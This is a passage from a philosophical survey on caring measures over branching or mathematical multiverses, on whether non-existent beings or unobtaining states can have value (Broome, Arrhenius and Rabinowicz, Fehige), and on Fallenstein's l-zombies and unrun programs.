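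Greaves insists that a successor in a low-weight branch is fully real, because being real is all or nothing. She therefore chose the caring reading over "reality fluid" six years before Dai listed the two readings. Physics supplies her weights, so they are not arbitrary, as Dai's are. She admits that she may have to accept without further argument that people should care in proportion to these weights. She compares this to caring about one's own future, which most people think is reasonable even though they couldn't prove it to someone who disagreed.

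If all the successors are equally real, it seems more natural to care about them equally. Greaves replies that there is no definite number of successors to divide the caring among. Physicists can divide the universe into branches more or less finely, and a slight change in the division can greatly change how many branches contain a given outcome while barely changing their total weight. This is a good reply within quantum mechanics, but Garrabrant cannot use it because no physical theory gives weights for all mathematical structures.

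Price thinks Greaves is right to ask what Alice cares about, but denies that Alice must maximise a weighted sum. He says decision theory lets people care about anything, provided it is real. If all the branches are real, Alice can care about how good and bad fortune are spread among them. Price compares a will that leaves $1,000 to each of seven children with one that leaves $1,100 each to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Nobody is worse off under the second will, but many people would think it worse because it is unfair.

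He also imagines losing his right leg to a shark. A clinic offers to copy his left leg and attach the copy where the right one was. He is happy to accept the small risks of surgery. Then he learns that the clinic will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up in another ward with no legs. This bothers him, and it would bother him just as much if the other ward were in a branch with a very low weight.

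People usually justify ignoring an unlikely harm by saying that it probably won't happen to anyone, but if every branch is real, it certainly happens to someone. Greaves can answer that decision theorists always impose some conditions on preferences beyond consistency. But Price's examples show that these conditions are less obviously right when all the outcomes happen to a group of real people than when only one outcome will happen. Dai and Garrabrant do not claim that rationality requires anyone's caring to take the form of a weighted sum, so Price does not refute them. He does show that believing all the worlds are real could give someone a reason to choose differently, so the caring reading may change ordinary behaviour.

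### Whether anything matters if every world is real

The philosopher David Lewis was the best-known defender of the claim that all possible worlds are equally real. Critics charged that this claim made moral effort pointless, because the total good and evil across all worlds stays the same whatever you do. If you rescue a drowning child, there is still a world where someone just like you lets a child just like this one drown.

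A similar problem arises even in a single infinite universe. Bostrom (2011) points out in *Infinite Ethics* that such a universe might contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy people. Judging acts by the total amount of good and bad then seems to imply that nothing anyone does makes a difference, because adding a finite amount to an infinite total leaves it infinite.

In his 1986 reply, Lewis accepted that nobody can change the total good across all worlds, but argued that people care instead about themselves, the others in their world, and whether they themselves act well. On his view, someone who lets the child drown has done wrong, whatever people in other worlds do. Only a completely impartial ethics, which aims to increase the total good across all worlds, would become pointless, and Lewis did not think that a serious problem.

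Lewis's reply works well for ordinary morality because most people don't care about creatures outside our world. In terms of caring weights, it puts all the weight on one's own world. But nobody knows exactly which world is their own, so Lewis still needs ordinary probabilities for that. The reply also doesn't help with B's case, since B does care about creatures outside our world and the reply leaves B free to do so.

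On LessWrong, people answered the charge by spreading their caring over many worlds so that the total stays finite. *Shock Level 5* (2010) gives the example of a chocolate bar turning into a hamster, which on this view is certain to happen somewhere. You don't worry about it because the worlds where it happens are complicated, and you care very little about them. Your decisions still make a difference because you are choosing for every copy of yourself.

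This is an odd way to describe not worrying. If your chocolate bar did turn into a hamster, you would care a great deal about what happened next. A defender can reply that you could then affect only the worlds where the bar had become a hamster, and multiplying every utility in those worlds by the same tiny number does not change which act is best. But this again explains only your choices, while the ordinary account, that you do not expect a hamster, also explains why you would be astonished to see one.

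### Adjusting values to fit a theory

A commenter on Dai's article asked why people who may choose their own weights should not give all the weight to worlds where everything turns out as they wish. One reply was that people cannot choose what they care about, any more than they can make themselves happy by deciding to assign infinite utility to everything. Anyone who became convinced that all worlds are real would probably not spend their savings on lottery tickets, which suggests that they already care more about orderly worlds. The first commenter answered that he had tried wishful thinking when he was younger and it had failed. He took this as evidence about the world he was in, not about what he cared about.

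Daniel Kokotajlo developed the objection in 2014, in the comments on *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, a response to Garrabrant by the mathematician Benja Fallenstein (Benya 2014). Kokotajlo argued that anyone can reconcile any theory with normal behaviour by adjusting their values. Suppose someone believes that a teapot orbits the sun between Mars and Jupiter, and also that the universe is so big that everything possible happens somewhere. He can say that he cares most about the copies of himself who live in solar systems with such a teapot, and nobody can prove him wrong.

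Kokotajlo also doubted that Garrabrant really valued simplicity. He predicted that if someone discovered an objective measure over worlds that favoured simple ones, Garrabrant would gladly go back to valuing all worlds equally. Garrabrant agreed that he would adopt the objective measure, but did not see this as a problem for his view. He said each world has one weight, and his own weights are a substitute for objective ones, which he thinks do not exist, so he would not count simplicity twice. On the teapot, he conceded that there is no objective difference between the believer's weights and his own. He compared this to his belief that killing is bad. Knowing that someone could have other values does not make killing seem any less bad to him.

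This answers the charge of insincerity but not the charge that the method is too easy. Kokotajlo imagined a society whose members disagree about which worlds count as simple, and so about what to expect from a huge particle collider. On Garrabrant's view they disagree only about values, so the experiment cannot settle their disagreement. The losing side can say that they never made a prediction and simply turned out to live in a more complicated world than the ones they care about most. Greaves wanted a caring measure partly to prevent this. Her weights come from quantum mechanics itself, so an experiment whose results belong mostly to low-weight branches counts against the theory. An unexpected result doesn't count against any theory on Garrabrant's view, because the sets of weights come from the people who hold them.

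### People in complicated worlds

A commenter on the dialogue, Kutta, objected that Garrabrant seems to treat people unfairly if he cares about them less when their world has complicated laws. Kutta could understand preferring simple physics and caring about people, but not caring less about people because their physics is ugly. Monkeys, for example, do not care how complicated the laws governing their atoms are, and their daily lives could be the same either way.

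Dai answered by asking what it would mean to care about everyone equally when there are infinitely many possible programs. He suggested dividing one's caring in half between programs that begin with 0 and programs that begin with 1, then dividing each half again according to the second bit, and so on. If a world's laws take 10 bits to state, and the machine ignores all later bits, that world gets 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024, of the total. A world whose laws take 13 bits gets 1/8,192, an eighth as much. So someone can treat every string of bits alike and still give simple worlds more weight, because more strings produce them. Dai described this as caring about everyone equally while there are more copies of some people than of others. Garrabrant used the same justification but would not say "more copies", because he does not think there is any measure of how many there are apart from the one he chooses.

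The answer shows that someone can favour simple worlds without disliking complicated ones. But it does not give a neutral standard of equality, because the shares depend on which machine reads the strings, and another machine would give larger shares to other worlds. Kutta could also reasonably ask why equal treatment of people should be defined through strings of bits.

Fallenstein raised a different difficulty, which is how steeply the weights fall. Consider a world with our laws plus one extra event, in which a bell rings and a voice tells everyone on Earth that they live in a mathematical multiverse without a measure. A program for this world has to be longer than a program for our laws alone. If it is 100 bits longer, the world gets less than a million-million-millionth of the weight of a world with only our laws. Yet Fallenstein would still call it "pretty simple" and care about it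 a good deal. B seems to be in the same position. When A says that the creatures' rule takes millions of bits, B becomes less hopeful for them but keeps some hope, whereas halving the weight for every bit would leave practically none.

Garrabrant said he had felt the same at first but later thought he might care about simplicity that much. He suspected that the resistance came from a feeling that many identical copies of a good thing are worth less than many different good things, and that this feeling might not apply to universes that never interact. Fallenstein replied that this missed the point, and seems to be right, because describing the weights as equal shares for strings does not change how little of the total goes to the world with the voice.

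Dai was cautious about this. In the same discussion he said that people who use the universal distribution to make predictions do not need it to be the right one, only not too far from the right one, since enough evidence will then correct it. He thought something similar might be true of caring. A human brain holds a finite amount of information, so nobody's caring can differ too much from some weighting by simplicity, but it doesn't follow that anyone does or should care about simplicity as such.

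### Matolcsi's weights

Matolcsi ends his 2026 series of articles by rejecting both "reality fluid" and Garrabrant's weights. He objects to reality fluid because nobody could detect it. If the far side of a room were less real than the near side, a person who walked across would notice nothing. Reality fluid would also reward strange behaviour. If the moments that are easiest to describe were the most real, a civilisation could make itself more real by building the largest golden obelisk in the universe, because "the people with the largest obelisk" is a short description. Its rivals would then have a reason to build larger ones.

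Matolcsi (2026), in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, agrees with Dai and Garrabrant that the weights express caring, but he sees no reason to base them on simplicity. He could just as well rank worlds by how dramatic they are and give half his caring to the most dramatic, a quarter to the next, and so on. He estimates that simplicity accounts for only about 0.1% of what he cares about. He also thinks it is cheating to start from a preference for simple worlds, because people find simplicity attractive only after seeing how well simple laws explain our world.

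He nevertheless ends up acting almost as Garrabrant does, because he can do little for most of the worlds he cares about. Someone who sees objects fall at the same rate and meets no dragons is probably not in the most dramatic possible world. She could still affect it if, say, a god there had made our orderly world as a training ground, but there are countless stories like this, and each deserves little weight. Matolcsi gives such stories 0.1% and then divides by four because they are so contrived. The share of his influence that still concerns worlds he values for reasons other than simplicity is then:

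(0.999 × 0.001 × 0.25) / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.001 × 0.25) ≈ 20%

He reduces this to 10% because he seems to live at an unusually important time if the world is as it appears, and then to 1% because he has so little idea what would help the other worlds. In practice, he says, he should perhaps call his grandparents a little more often.

Matolcsi says that the numbers are more or less made up, and the result is sensitive to them. Without the division by four, the 20% would be 50%. His approach avoids one of Kokotajlo's complaints, since he does not choose his weights to match what he has observed. But he has to judge how contrived each story about a dramatic world is, and his weights depend on those judgements as Garrabrant's depended on a preference for simplicity. Someone with the same values and evidence who found the stories less contrived could live very differently.

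### Doing without the worlds

Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the 2014 discussion, thought that everyone was asking about the wrong thing. A person making a decision has only a map to work with, by which he meant her own picture of what might happen and how good it would be. People with the same map will act the same way whichever world they are in, so which worlds exist makes no difference to the decision. On this account, a multiverse without a measure is only the language she uses to describe events in her map, and the weights are her judgements about those events.

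Nesov also attributed people's expectation of simplicity to evolution, which eliminated creatures that expected things to happen because they had never happened before. He admitted that he relied on his own preference for simple explanations in choosing this one over magic.

As an account of decisions, this proposal assumes less than the others, since it needs neither real worlds nor degrees of reality. It is also close to Jeffrey's theory. But it explains less about what people want. B does not hope for a map on which the creatures survive, because B could get one by miscalculating and would not be satisfied with it.

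## Whether value requires existence

The fact that B values the creatures' survival doesn't settle whether their survival would be good, either in itself or for them. In the 1890s Meinong and his former student Christian von Ehrenfels disagreed about what it is to value something, including whether people can value what they know does not exist. Later philosophers have asked whether such things can have value.

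### Feeling and desire

Meinong worked on value before he published his theory of non-existent objects. *Objects and Objectives, Dignitatives and Desideratives* (2017) traces his interest in value to a book of 1894, in which he treated valuing as a feeling. On this view, to value a thing is to be pleased that it exists, so a person who values it has to believe that it exists.

Ehrenfels wrote his dissertation under Meinong at Graz, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Christian von Ehrenfels*, but unlike Meinong he explained value by desire. On his view, people say that things have value because they desire them, rather than desiring them because they detect value in them. According to Smith's *The Theory of Value of Christian von Ehrenfels*, this has an awkward consequence, because people cannot desire what they know they already have. A violinist who owns a fine violin,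 for example, values it without desiring to own it. Ehrenfels therefore said that, strictly speaking, only things that do not exist have value, and that existing things would have value if they did not exist.

His considered definition, which is less odd, is that a thing's value is its desirability. It therefore has value for a person who desires it, or who would desire it if she were not convinced that it exists. How much value it has depends on how differently she feels when she vividly imagines it existing and when she imagines it not existing.

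Ponce de León believed in the Fountain of Youth, so he could value it on both Meinong's 1894 account and Ehrenfels's. Someone who knows the fountain doesn't exist cannot be pleased that it does, so on Meinong's account she does not value it. She may still wish it existed, and on Ehrenfels's account that is enough for her to value it. Ehrenfels seems right, since a person who stops believing in the fountain can still think it would be good to have.

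Ehrenfels also thought that value is a relation between a person and an object, not a property of the object. If it were a property of the object, the value that the Norman victory of 1066 has for French people today would have ended when the battle did. He thought that the relation between person and object, like the relation between a thought and what it is about, does not require both to exist at the same time.

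This supports B less than it seems to. Value in Ehrenfels's sense is always value for someone with desires, so his theory shows only that people can value what does not exist. He also thought that when people desire something, they place it among the causes and effects surrounding them. Someone who wishes that Socrates had been acquitted imagines the acquittal as part of the history that led to the present. Smith infers that nobody really wishes for events in parallel universes with which they could have no causal contact. B appears to have such a wish, and the theory gives no good reason to think B is mistaken about having it.

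### States of affairs that do not obtain

Ehrenfels noticed that, strictly speaking, people desire states of affairs rather than things. They desire that a thing exist, or that they own it. The modern debate is about whether states of affairs that do not obtain have value. For example, universal happiness does not obtain, but it may still be good, or it may only be that it would be good if it obtained.

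One argument that peace is already good during a war comes from the *fitting-attitude* theory of value, which explains what is good as what it is fitting to favour. Brentano, who taught both Meinong and Ehrenfels, held an early version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* quotes his statement that the good is "that which is worthy of love". If being good is being worthy of love, then peace is good even during a war, because it is worth loving and wanting even when it does not obtain.

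Noah Lemos thought this the strongest argument for the view in 1994, but he rejected its conclusion. He thought a state has to obtain to be good, and suspected that the fitting-attitude theory was wrong. Michael Zimmerman raised a related worry in 2001. States of affairs are abstract, so universal happiness exists as a state of affairs even in a world full of misery. If it is good whether or not it obtains, that world seems to contain a very great good. One can answer that a world's value depends only on the valuable states that obtain in it. Zimmerman saw the point of this answer but still thought it a problem to say that a state has value for its own sake when it does not obtain.

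Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, reply that he does not explain why this is a problem. They accept that a state can be valuable without adding value to the actual world. Others object that an abstract state of affairs only represents happiness, and a representation is not good in the way happy people are. This is like the complaint that an abstract fountain would have been no use to Ponce de León.

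Arrhenius and Rabinowicz have a better argument about comparisons. Peace is better than war, but the two cannot both obtain in the same place at the same time. If "better than" held only between states that obtain, it could never hold between incompatible states, which are the ones people usually need to compare. One could instead compare how good peace would be with how good war would be, since degrees of goodness are abstract and can exist together. But many philosophers think that comparisons come first and that we derive degrees of goodness from them, much as the traveller's utility for Bangkok came from comparing it with lotteries. The argument makes it hard to deny that states which do not obtain can be better or worse than others, but it gives less support to the claim that any of them is simply good.

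### Happy birds that nobody can favour

The fitting-attitude theory has another difficulty that affects Lemos's argument. In *No good fit*, Bykvist (2009) argues that, on many accounts of favouring, some good states are impossible or irrational to favour. The standard example is a world that has happy egrets but never contains anyone capable of favouring anything. The egrets' happiness seems good. But if favouring this state means being pleased that it obtains, a person who favours it must believe that it obtains, and therefore that nobody like her exists.

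She could merely imagine the egrets and feel glad for them. Bykvist thinks this avoids the impossibility but runs into another problem, because good reasons for a feeling can be unrelated to the value of its object. For example, it is fitting to grieve more for a friend than for a stranger, although the friend's death may be no worse. He concludes that the prospects for a version of the theory that does not already rely on the idea of value "look bleak".

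Hurtig (2018), in *The fitting attitudes analysis of value*, makes a related point. If the actual world contained only egrets, anyone who could favour their happiness would be merely possible. The theory would have to explain how someone in a non-actual situation could favour what is valuable in the actual one. Hurtig presents this as a burden for the theory, not a refutation.

These objections weaken the argument from worthiness of love, but the argument from comparisons does not depend on that one. In practice the two sides differ little. Both can say that peace is worth bringing about, and neither has to say that the world is better because of a peace that never comes. Similarly, the survival of the creatures in the Game of Life might be a valuable state of affairs, but if it never happens, it adds nothing to the value of the actual world.

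### Broome's argument

Being good *for* someone is different, because it involves a person as well as a state of affairs. If Clara has a good life, it is natural to think that this is better for her than never existing would have been.

Whether existing can be better or worse for someone than not existing matters to anyone who accepts the *person-affecting restriction*, which says that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Suppose two policies affect people now alive equally, but one leads to a future population with excellent lives and the other to an equally large population of different people with hellish lives. If existing is never better or worse for anyone than not existing, neither policy is better for anyone. The restriction then implies that the first policy is no better than the second, which is very hard to believe.

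John Broome argued in 1999 that existence cannot be better for Clara. His argument has these steps:

1. Suppose that it is better for Clara to exist than never to have existed.
2. Then if she had never existed, that would have been worse for her.
3. But if she had never existed, there would have been no Clara.
4. So it could not have been worse for her.
5. Steps 2 and 4 contradict each other, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

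By the same reasoning, a life of unbroken torment would not be worse for someone than never existing. That makes the conclusion less appealing but does not show which step is wrong.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject step 2. They treat "better for" as a relation between three things: Clara, the state of her having her life, and the state of her never existing. They also assume, as a serious actualist would, that a relation can hold only if everything it relates exists. The two states are abstract, so they exist whichever of them obtains. Clara is alive, so she exists too, and the relation can hold. In a world without Clara, the relation cannot hold, so nothing is better or worse for her. Never existing *is* therefore worse for Clara than her life, but it does not follow that it *would have been* worse for her if she had never existed.

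Clara can prefer having lived to never having lived, but this doesn't imply that she would have been sorry if she had never lived. The philosopher Krister Bykvist accepts this about preference but thinks "better for" is different. According to his *accessibility* principle, if one outcome is better for a person than another, it would still be better for her whichever of the two came about.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz say that this principle seems obvious only because we usually compare outcomes in which the person exists. They propose restricting it to those cases. This plausibly explains the principle's appeal, but Bykvist has a reason for it that does not depend on which outcomes we usually compare.

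### Welfare levels and guardian angels

Bykvist's reason is that "better for" seems to compare amounts of welfare. If Clara has a welfare of 60 in one outcome and 40 in another, the first is better for her. If she does not exist in the second outcome, there is no number to compare with the 60. Bykvist concludes in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence* that nothing has value for a person who does not exist, "not even neutral value".

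He still allows that creating someone can be good or bad for them, but not better or worse for them. *Possible People* takes the same position and points out its advantage. If Clara's creation was good for her but not better for her, nothing follows about how bad it would have been for her never to exist. We can then object to the policy that leads to hellish lives on the grounds that those lives would be bad for the people who had them. But this gives up the person-affecting restriction as stated, since the better policy is still not better for anyone.

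To keep the comparison between existence and non-existence, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz need an account of "better for" that does not require a person to have a level of welfare in both outcomes. They ask us to imagine that Clara has a guardian angel who cares only about her. An outcome is better for Clara if her angel would prefer it for her sake. When Clara exists in both outcomes, the angel prefers the one in which she has more welfare. When she exists in only one, the angel prefers that she exist if her life is good and that she not exist if her life is bad. In the more serious version of the proposal, which needs no angel, an outcome is better for Clara if one ought to prefer it for her sake.

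Arrhenius and Rabinowicz admit a difficulty with "for her sake". If it means "caring only about what is better for her", the account is circular. If it means something else, the account may give the wrong results. Perhaps we ought to want a friend, for her own sake, to feel sorrow at other people's suffering because it would make her a better person, though it is not obvious that the sorrow would be good for her. They think even a circular account can be useful, because it can show how ideas we already have are connected. But it will not persuade someone who believes that "better for" compares welfare levels, since that person will expect the angel to compare them too.

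Another objection is that an abstract state does nothing for Clara. What is good for her is actually living, which cannot coexist with her never living. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that the same objection would apply to comparing peace with war. This is fair, because hardly anyone is willing to give up all comparisons between incompatible outcomes.

### Zero welfare for people who never exist

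The philosopher Melinda Roberts argues that a person who never exists has a welfare of zero. Her example is Nora, whose life contains more bad than good. If Nora had never existed, Roberts says, she would have had no properties, and this empty set of properties adds up to zero welfare. If Nora's life has a welfare of −10, never existing would have been better for her by 10. The legal scholar Matthew Adler has tentatively proposed giving possible people a utility of zero in outcomes where they do not exist.

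Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find Roberts's version contradictory, because having zero welfare is itself a property, and she says that Nora would have had no properties. But her claim can be read more charitably using Plantinga's distinction between having a property and failing to have one. "Nora has no welfare" can mean that Nora has a welfare of zero, as she would if her pleasures and pains exactly balanced, or only that it is false that Nora has any welfare, which is true if she doesn't exist. Similarly, Nora's pleasures and pains add up to zero in a world without her because there is nothing to add, and the sum of no numbers is zero.

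This reading removes the contradiction, but it also removes most of the argument. The zero is now part of a method of calculation, and using it to represent Nora's absence needs a justification. If we assigned −20 instead, her life at −10 would come out better for her than never existing. To justify choosing zero, Roberts would have to explain why a bad life is worse for Nora than no life, which is the claim that the zero was meant to support. The economist Partha Dasgupta objected that we do not find the zero level of well-being by comparing a life with non-existence, because the unborn are not a class of people.

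Nils Holtug also thinks that existence can be better or worse for a person. He can think this without saying that people who never exist have a level of welfare, since Arrhenius and Rabinowicz cite him for reasoning close to their own.

Each side gives up something plausible. Broome and Bykvist reject step 1, the natural thought that Clara's good life is better for her than never existing, and for the same reason they must deny that a life of torment could be worse for someone than never existing. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject step 2, so they must accept that "better for" does not always compare welfare. Roberts accepts that there would have been no Nora but rejects step 4, so she must explain how something can be better or worse for a person who does not exist. Step 3 would fail on some views of existence. If Williamson is right, Clara would have existed anyway as something non-concrete,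 though he leaves open whether such a thing could have welfare. If Lewis is right, she would have been a concrete person in another world.

Logic alone does not decide between Bykvist's view and that of Arrhenius and Rabinowicz. If someone could explain caring about a person for her own sake without relying on the idea of what is better for her, the angel's preferences would give the comparison a basis. If no such explanation is possible, "better for" probably compares welfare, and Bykvist is right. But both sides already agree that it would not have been worse for Clara if she had never existed.

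### Keeping possible victims in view

This agreement is a problem for the person-affecting restriction. Suppose we can either create people with hellish lives or create nobody, and we rightly create nobody. Our choice was not better for anyone who exists, because the people it would have benefited were never created. The restriction then implies that creating nobody was no better than creating them.

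To fix this, Holtug proposed in 2004 that one outcome can be better than another only if it would be better for someone who would exist in at least one of the two. If we had created the people in hell, it would have been better for them not to exist, so not creating them can count as better. The revised principle takes the victims into account without attributing any properties to them in the actual world, where they do not exist.

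Holtug's principle only limits when one outcome can be better than another. It is tempting to add a second principle, that an outcome is better if it would be better for everyone who would exist in either one. Together with the claim that existing can be better for someone, this second principle leads to trouble. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show how with an argument that works as follows, with numbers added for illustration:

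| Outcome | The original 100 people | 9,900 additional people |
|---|---|---|
| First | Welfare of 80 each | Do not exist |
| Second | Welfare of 81 each | Welfare of 1 each |
| Third | Welfare of 2 each | Welfare of 2 each |

The second outcome is better than the first for the original people, who each gain 1. It is also better for the additional people, if a life barely worth living is better for them than no life. So it is better for everyone who would exist in either outcome, and by the second principle it is the better outcome. The third outcome has more total welfare than the second (20,000 against 18,000) and shares it equally, so anyone who dislikes inequality should think it at least as good. The third outcome is therefore better than the first, which means that a large population with lives barely worth living is better than a small one with very good lives. Derek Parfit named this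 the Repugnant Conclusion.

Some will take this as a reason to deny that existence can be better for anyone. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz mention two other responses, accepting the conclusion or doubting the principle that what is better for everyone is better. The argument therefore cannot settle the matter by itself, but it shows that Clara's case has consequences far beyond her own situation.

### Whether only actual people count

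A simpler position is *moral actualism*, the view that an act is right or wrong only because of its effects on actual people. It appeals to anyone who thinks that people who don't exist can't be wronged. Caspar Hare argues against it in *Voices from Another World* (2007).

The main difficulty is that our choices partly determine who is actual. Suppose a couple know that any child they conceive this month will live in constant pain. If they conceive the child, the child is actual, so the pain counts and they have acted wrongly. If they don't, there is no child whose pain counts, so conceiving one would have been permissible. Whether conceiving the child is wrong then depends on whether they do it. This makes actualism useless as advice, because the couple want to know whether it would be wrong before they decide.

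Bax (2023), in *What is Moral Actualism*, defends a version of moral actualism on which a person must exist now to be actual. This makes the answer stable, since the couple's decision cannot change who exists when they make it. But it also excludes the child's pain, even if the child will certainly be born, and any harm to people who will one day live near buried radioactive waste. Bax thinks this version fits ordinary moral intuitions better, but it seems to fit them worse in these cases.

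Hare suggests that what matters is sometimes what would have happened to whoever would have been in your position, even if that person never exists, rather than what would have happened to you. Suppose a mother could have waited a month and had a healthy child instead of a sick one. Waiting would not have made the sick child healthier, because a different child would have been born. But the mother's child, whichever child that was, would have been healthier. A parent who wants her child to be healthy usually wants this before there is any particular child in question, much as Quine's sailor wants relief from slooplessness without wanting a particular sloop. Her concern can count against conceiving now, although it need not be concern for the healthy child who never exists.

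R. M. Hare, an earlier philosopher with the same surname, went much further and claimed that never existing can harm a merely possible person. On that view, a childless couple who could have raised a happy child may have harmed that child and innumerable other possible people. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call the claim "seemingly preposterous". It faces the same objection as Roberts's zero, because a merely possible person has at most a possible level of welfare.

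Another way to regret that happy people never existed is to treat their absence as a loss to the world as a whole. *Against person affecting views* (2009) reaches this view from the principle that actual reasons must come from, and be on behalf of, things that actually exist, which include the world but not the missing people. Heyd denies that value can belong "to the world" at all, and ties it to the needs, interests and ideals of actual human beings. It does sound odd to say that a lifeless planet has suffered a loss. The claim is easier to accept if it means only that things are worse than they could have been, but then it no longer identifies anyone or anything on whose behalf to act.

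### Fehige's view of satisfied preferences

If people who never exist have no welfare, we can still ask whether it matters that their preferences are never satisfied. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues that it does not. He assumes that how good a world is depends only on the preferences in it and whether they are satisfied. His view, which he calls *antifrustrationism*, is that having a satisfied preference and having no preference are equally good, other things being equal.

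The view is plausible for many cravings. Suppose an advertisement makes someone crave a drink she had never thought about, and she buys it at once. If her only pleasure in it is the end of the craving, it is hard to see what she has gained. But if she could not get the drink, she would be worse off than if she had never seen the advertisement.

Only frustrated preferences then make a difference. If each counts as −1, someone with a thousand satisfied preferences and one frustrated preference contributes −1, while someone who never exists contributes nothing. Fehige does not need to assign a fictitious welfare level to people who never exist, because he adds up the preferences that a world contains, and those people have none in it. The couple who do not conceive the child in pain avoid many frustrated preferences, but a couple who do not conceive a happy child leave none of that child's preferences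 unsatisfied, because the child never exists to have any.

The difficulty with Fehige's view is that it makes an empty world better than nearly any inhabited one, because almost everybody has some unsatisfied preference. Even a world where people love their lives and have only trivial disappointments would be worse than an empty one. Someone who thinks that love or joy is good in itself will reject either Fehige's assumption that only preferences matter or his claim that satisfying a preference is no better than not having it. The claim fits a craving for a drink but not love for a friend, because few people would regard the friendship as only the removal of a want.

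Antifrustrationism also treats B differently from the creatures. If the creatures never exist, they have no preferences to frustrate, however much they would have wanted to live. B does exist and prefers that they survive. If the program's output is that they die out, B's preference may be frustrated even if B never learns of it, and on Fehige's view that frustration would make the actual world worse.

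## What an unrun program has, and what caring about it could mean

B's preference can be frustrated only if something settles whether the creatures survive. Running the program would settle it, but if nobody ever runs it, it is less clear what would. Someone who claims to care about an unrun program might want somebody to run it, want things to go well if somebody did, or want its instructions to lead to a certain result as a matter of mathematics.

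### The run, what would happen, and the output

One of the last two wishes can be fulfilled without the other. Suppose the rule leads from the starting pattern to the doomsday device going off. Suppose also that if A's colleagues restarted the simulation, they could not bear to watch and would edit the grid at the last moment to save everyone. Then the creatures would survive if somebody ran the program, although the program's output is an empty grid. A faulty memory chip could also save them by accidentally changing the grid.

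| What B might want | What would satisfy B | How someone could bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| That somebody runs the program | A physical process carries out the instructions | Restart the computers |
| That things would go well if somebody ran it | The people and machines that would run it would produce survival | Hire operators who would step in |
| That the program's output is survival | The rule and the starting pattern lead to survival | Apparently nobody can |

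The second wish is like wanting the smoke alarm in an empty house to work. It is partly about the actual world, because it concerns how actual people and machines would behave. B's hope is the third wish, because B told A that it concerned the laws of the creatures' world, not the simulation.

### Why the third wish is hard to describe

If propositions are sets of possible worlds, the third wish is hard to describe. The rule gives the same result in every world, so "The pattern leads to long, happy lives" is true in all worlds or in none. If it is true in all of them, B is hoping for the same proposition as "7 and 5 make 12", and if it is true in none, for the same proposition as "7 and 5 make 13".

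Under Jeffrey's formula, this prevents B from ranking happy lives above disaster. Suppose the only possible worlds are the dry walk and the wet walk without an umbrella, which together had a desirability of 6. If the pattern does lead to happy lives, the proposition that it does is true in both worlds, so its desirability is also 6, the same as that of "7 and 5 make 12" or "it will rain or it won't". If the pattern leads to disaster instead, the proposition has a probability of 0 and its desirability is undefined. B cannot even think that survival has an even chance, because a proposition that is true in every world has a probability of 1, and one that is true in no world has a probability of 0.

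B would not be satisfied to learn that "survive" meant "die out", so B's hope does not seem to be about the sentence "the creatures survive", even though that sentence could have meant something else and so could have been true or false.

A better solution is to use finer-grained propositions. We could build propositions out of parts, so that the one about the creatures contains the rule and the starting pattern, while the one about arithmetic contains 7, 5 and 12. Or we could add impossible worlds, as Priest does, so that the two propositions are true in different sets of worlds. But it is hard to say how fine-grained propositions should be. If every difference in the parts or their order counts, then "7 and 5 make 12" differs from "5 and 7 make 12", and the theory lets someone prefer one to the other.

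Another solution relies on B's uncertainty about mathematics. Nesov points out in *Controlling Constant Programs* that a program without inputs determines its own output, but that doesn't mean anyone can work out what the output is. B can therefore consider two stories, one where the creatures survive and one where they perish. One story contains a contradiction, but B cannot find it. B can give each story a probability of 1/2 and hope for the first, as someone might hope that a distant digit of pi is a 7.

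This also goes beyond possible worlds, because one of the stories could not have happened, but it needs only stories that B has not yet ruled out. It therefore explains hope better than regret. If someone proves that the creatures die out, the probability of survival falls to zero. B may still wish the rule had led somewhere else, but uncertainty can no longer explain what B is wishing for.

### Fallenstein's l-zombies

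The creatures are supposed to have minds, so the unrun program contains possible people. Benja Fallenstein called a possible person of this kind an *l-zombie*, or logical zombie, by analogy with the zombies that philosophers discuss, which have normal human bodies and brains and behave normally but are not conscious. An l-zombie is a human being who could have existed but does not. It is a program that would compute a person's thoughts, including "I think, therefore I am", if anybody ran it. Nobody ever does, so it is not conscious. If unrun programs turn out to be conscious anyway, then by definition there are no l-zombies.

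Fallenstein suspects, for a different reason, that there are no l-zombies. The universe may well be large enough for every possible human brain to exist somewhere. But this is not certain, so Fallenstein asks how people should reason if l-zombies are possible. This is difficult because an l-zombie's program would produce the same argument you would, that it has conscious experiences and so cannot be an l-zombie.

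If that makes the argument worthless, you should conclude that you are almost certainly an l-zombie, because most possible human experiences belong to programs that nobody runs, unless the physical world is enormous. You can't rule this out by pointing to the simple laws your world seems to follow, even if they make it more likely to be real, because some possible program starts with you already remembering the evidence for them. And even if the simple laws are real, you would need a reason to think they produced you, and your only reason is that you are here.

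Fallenstein could not accept this conclusion, and provisionally endorses treating your experience as evidence that you physically exist. Every l-zombie whose program reasons this way will wrongly conclude that it physically exists too. But nobody experiences those wrong thoughts, so every thought of this kind that anybody does experience is correct.

The defence is better than it may seem. If everyone with a lottery ticket believed they had won, the winners would be right, but millions of losers would be wrong and would experience being wrong. Fallenstein's rule has no such losers. The defence does assume that a mistake does no harm if nobody experiences it, and someone who thinks unrun minds matter might not accept that. Fallenstein also accepts that the defence fails when an unrun program's decision affects the actual world, and describes a coin toss in which this happens. Fallenstein remained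 uneasy about the whole picture, because mathematics would explain everything a person says, including "I am conscious", while actually being conscious would require something more.

### Whether an unrun program says anything

Several commenters denied that an l-zombie could be wrong about anything, because it never says or thinks anything. Garrabrant replied that pi has a googolth digit (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros) even if nobody calculates it. He said a decision procedure likewise has an output even if nobody runs it, and we just don't know what the output is.

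His main critic answered that an unrun program has only something that *would be* its output if somebody ran it. The critic thought that Fallenstein had mixed up two situations. In one, nobody runs the program, so it is not conscious and doesn't claim to be. In the other, somebody runs it and it truthfully claims to be conscious. A program that wrongly says it is conscious would have to combine the claim from the second situation with the lack of consciousness from the first. The comparison with pi fails, on this view, because calculating pi does not change its digits, but running a program changes whether it has said anything.

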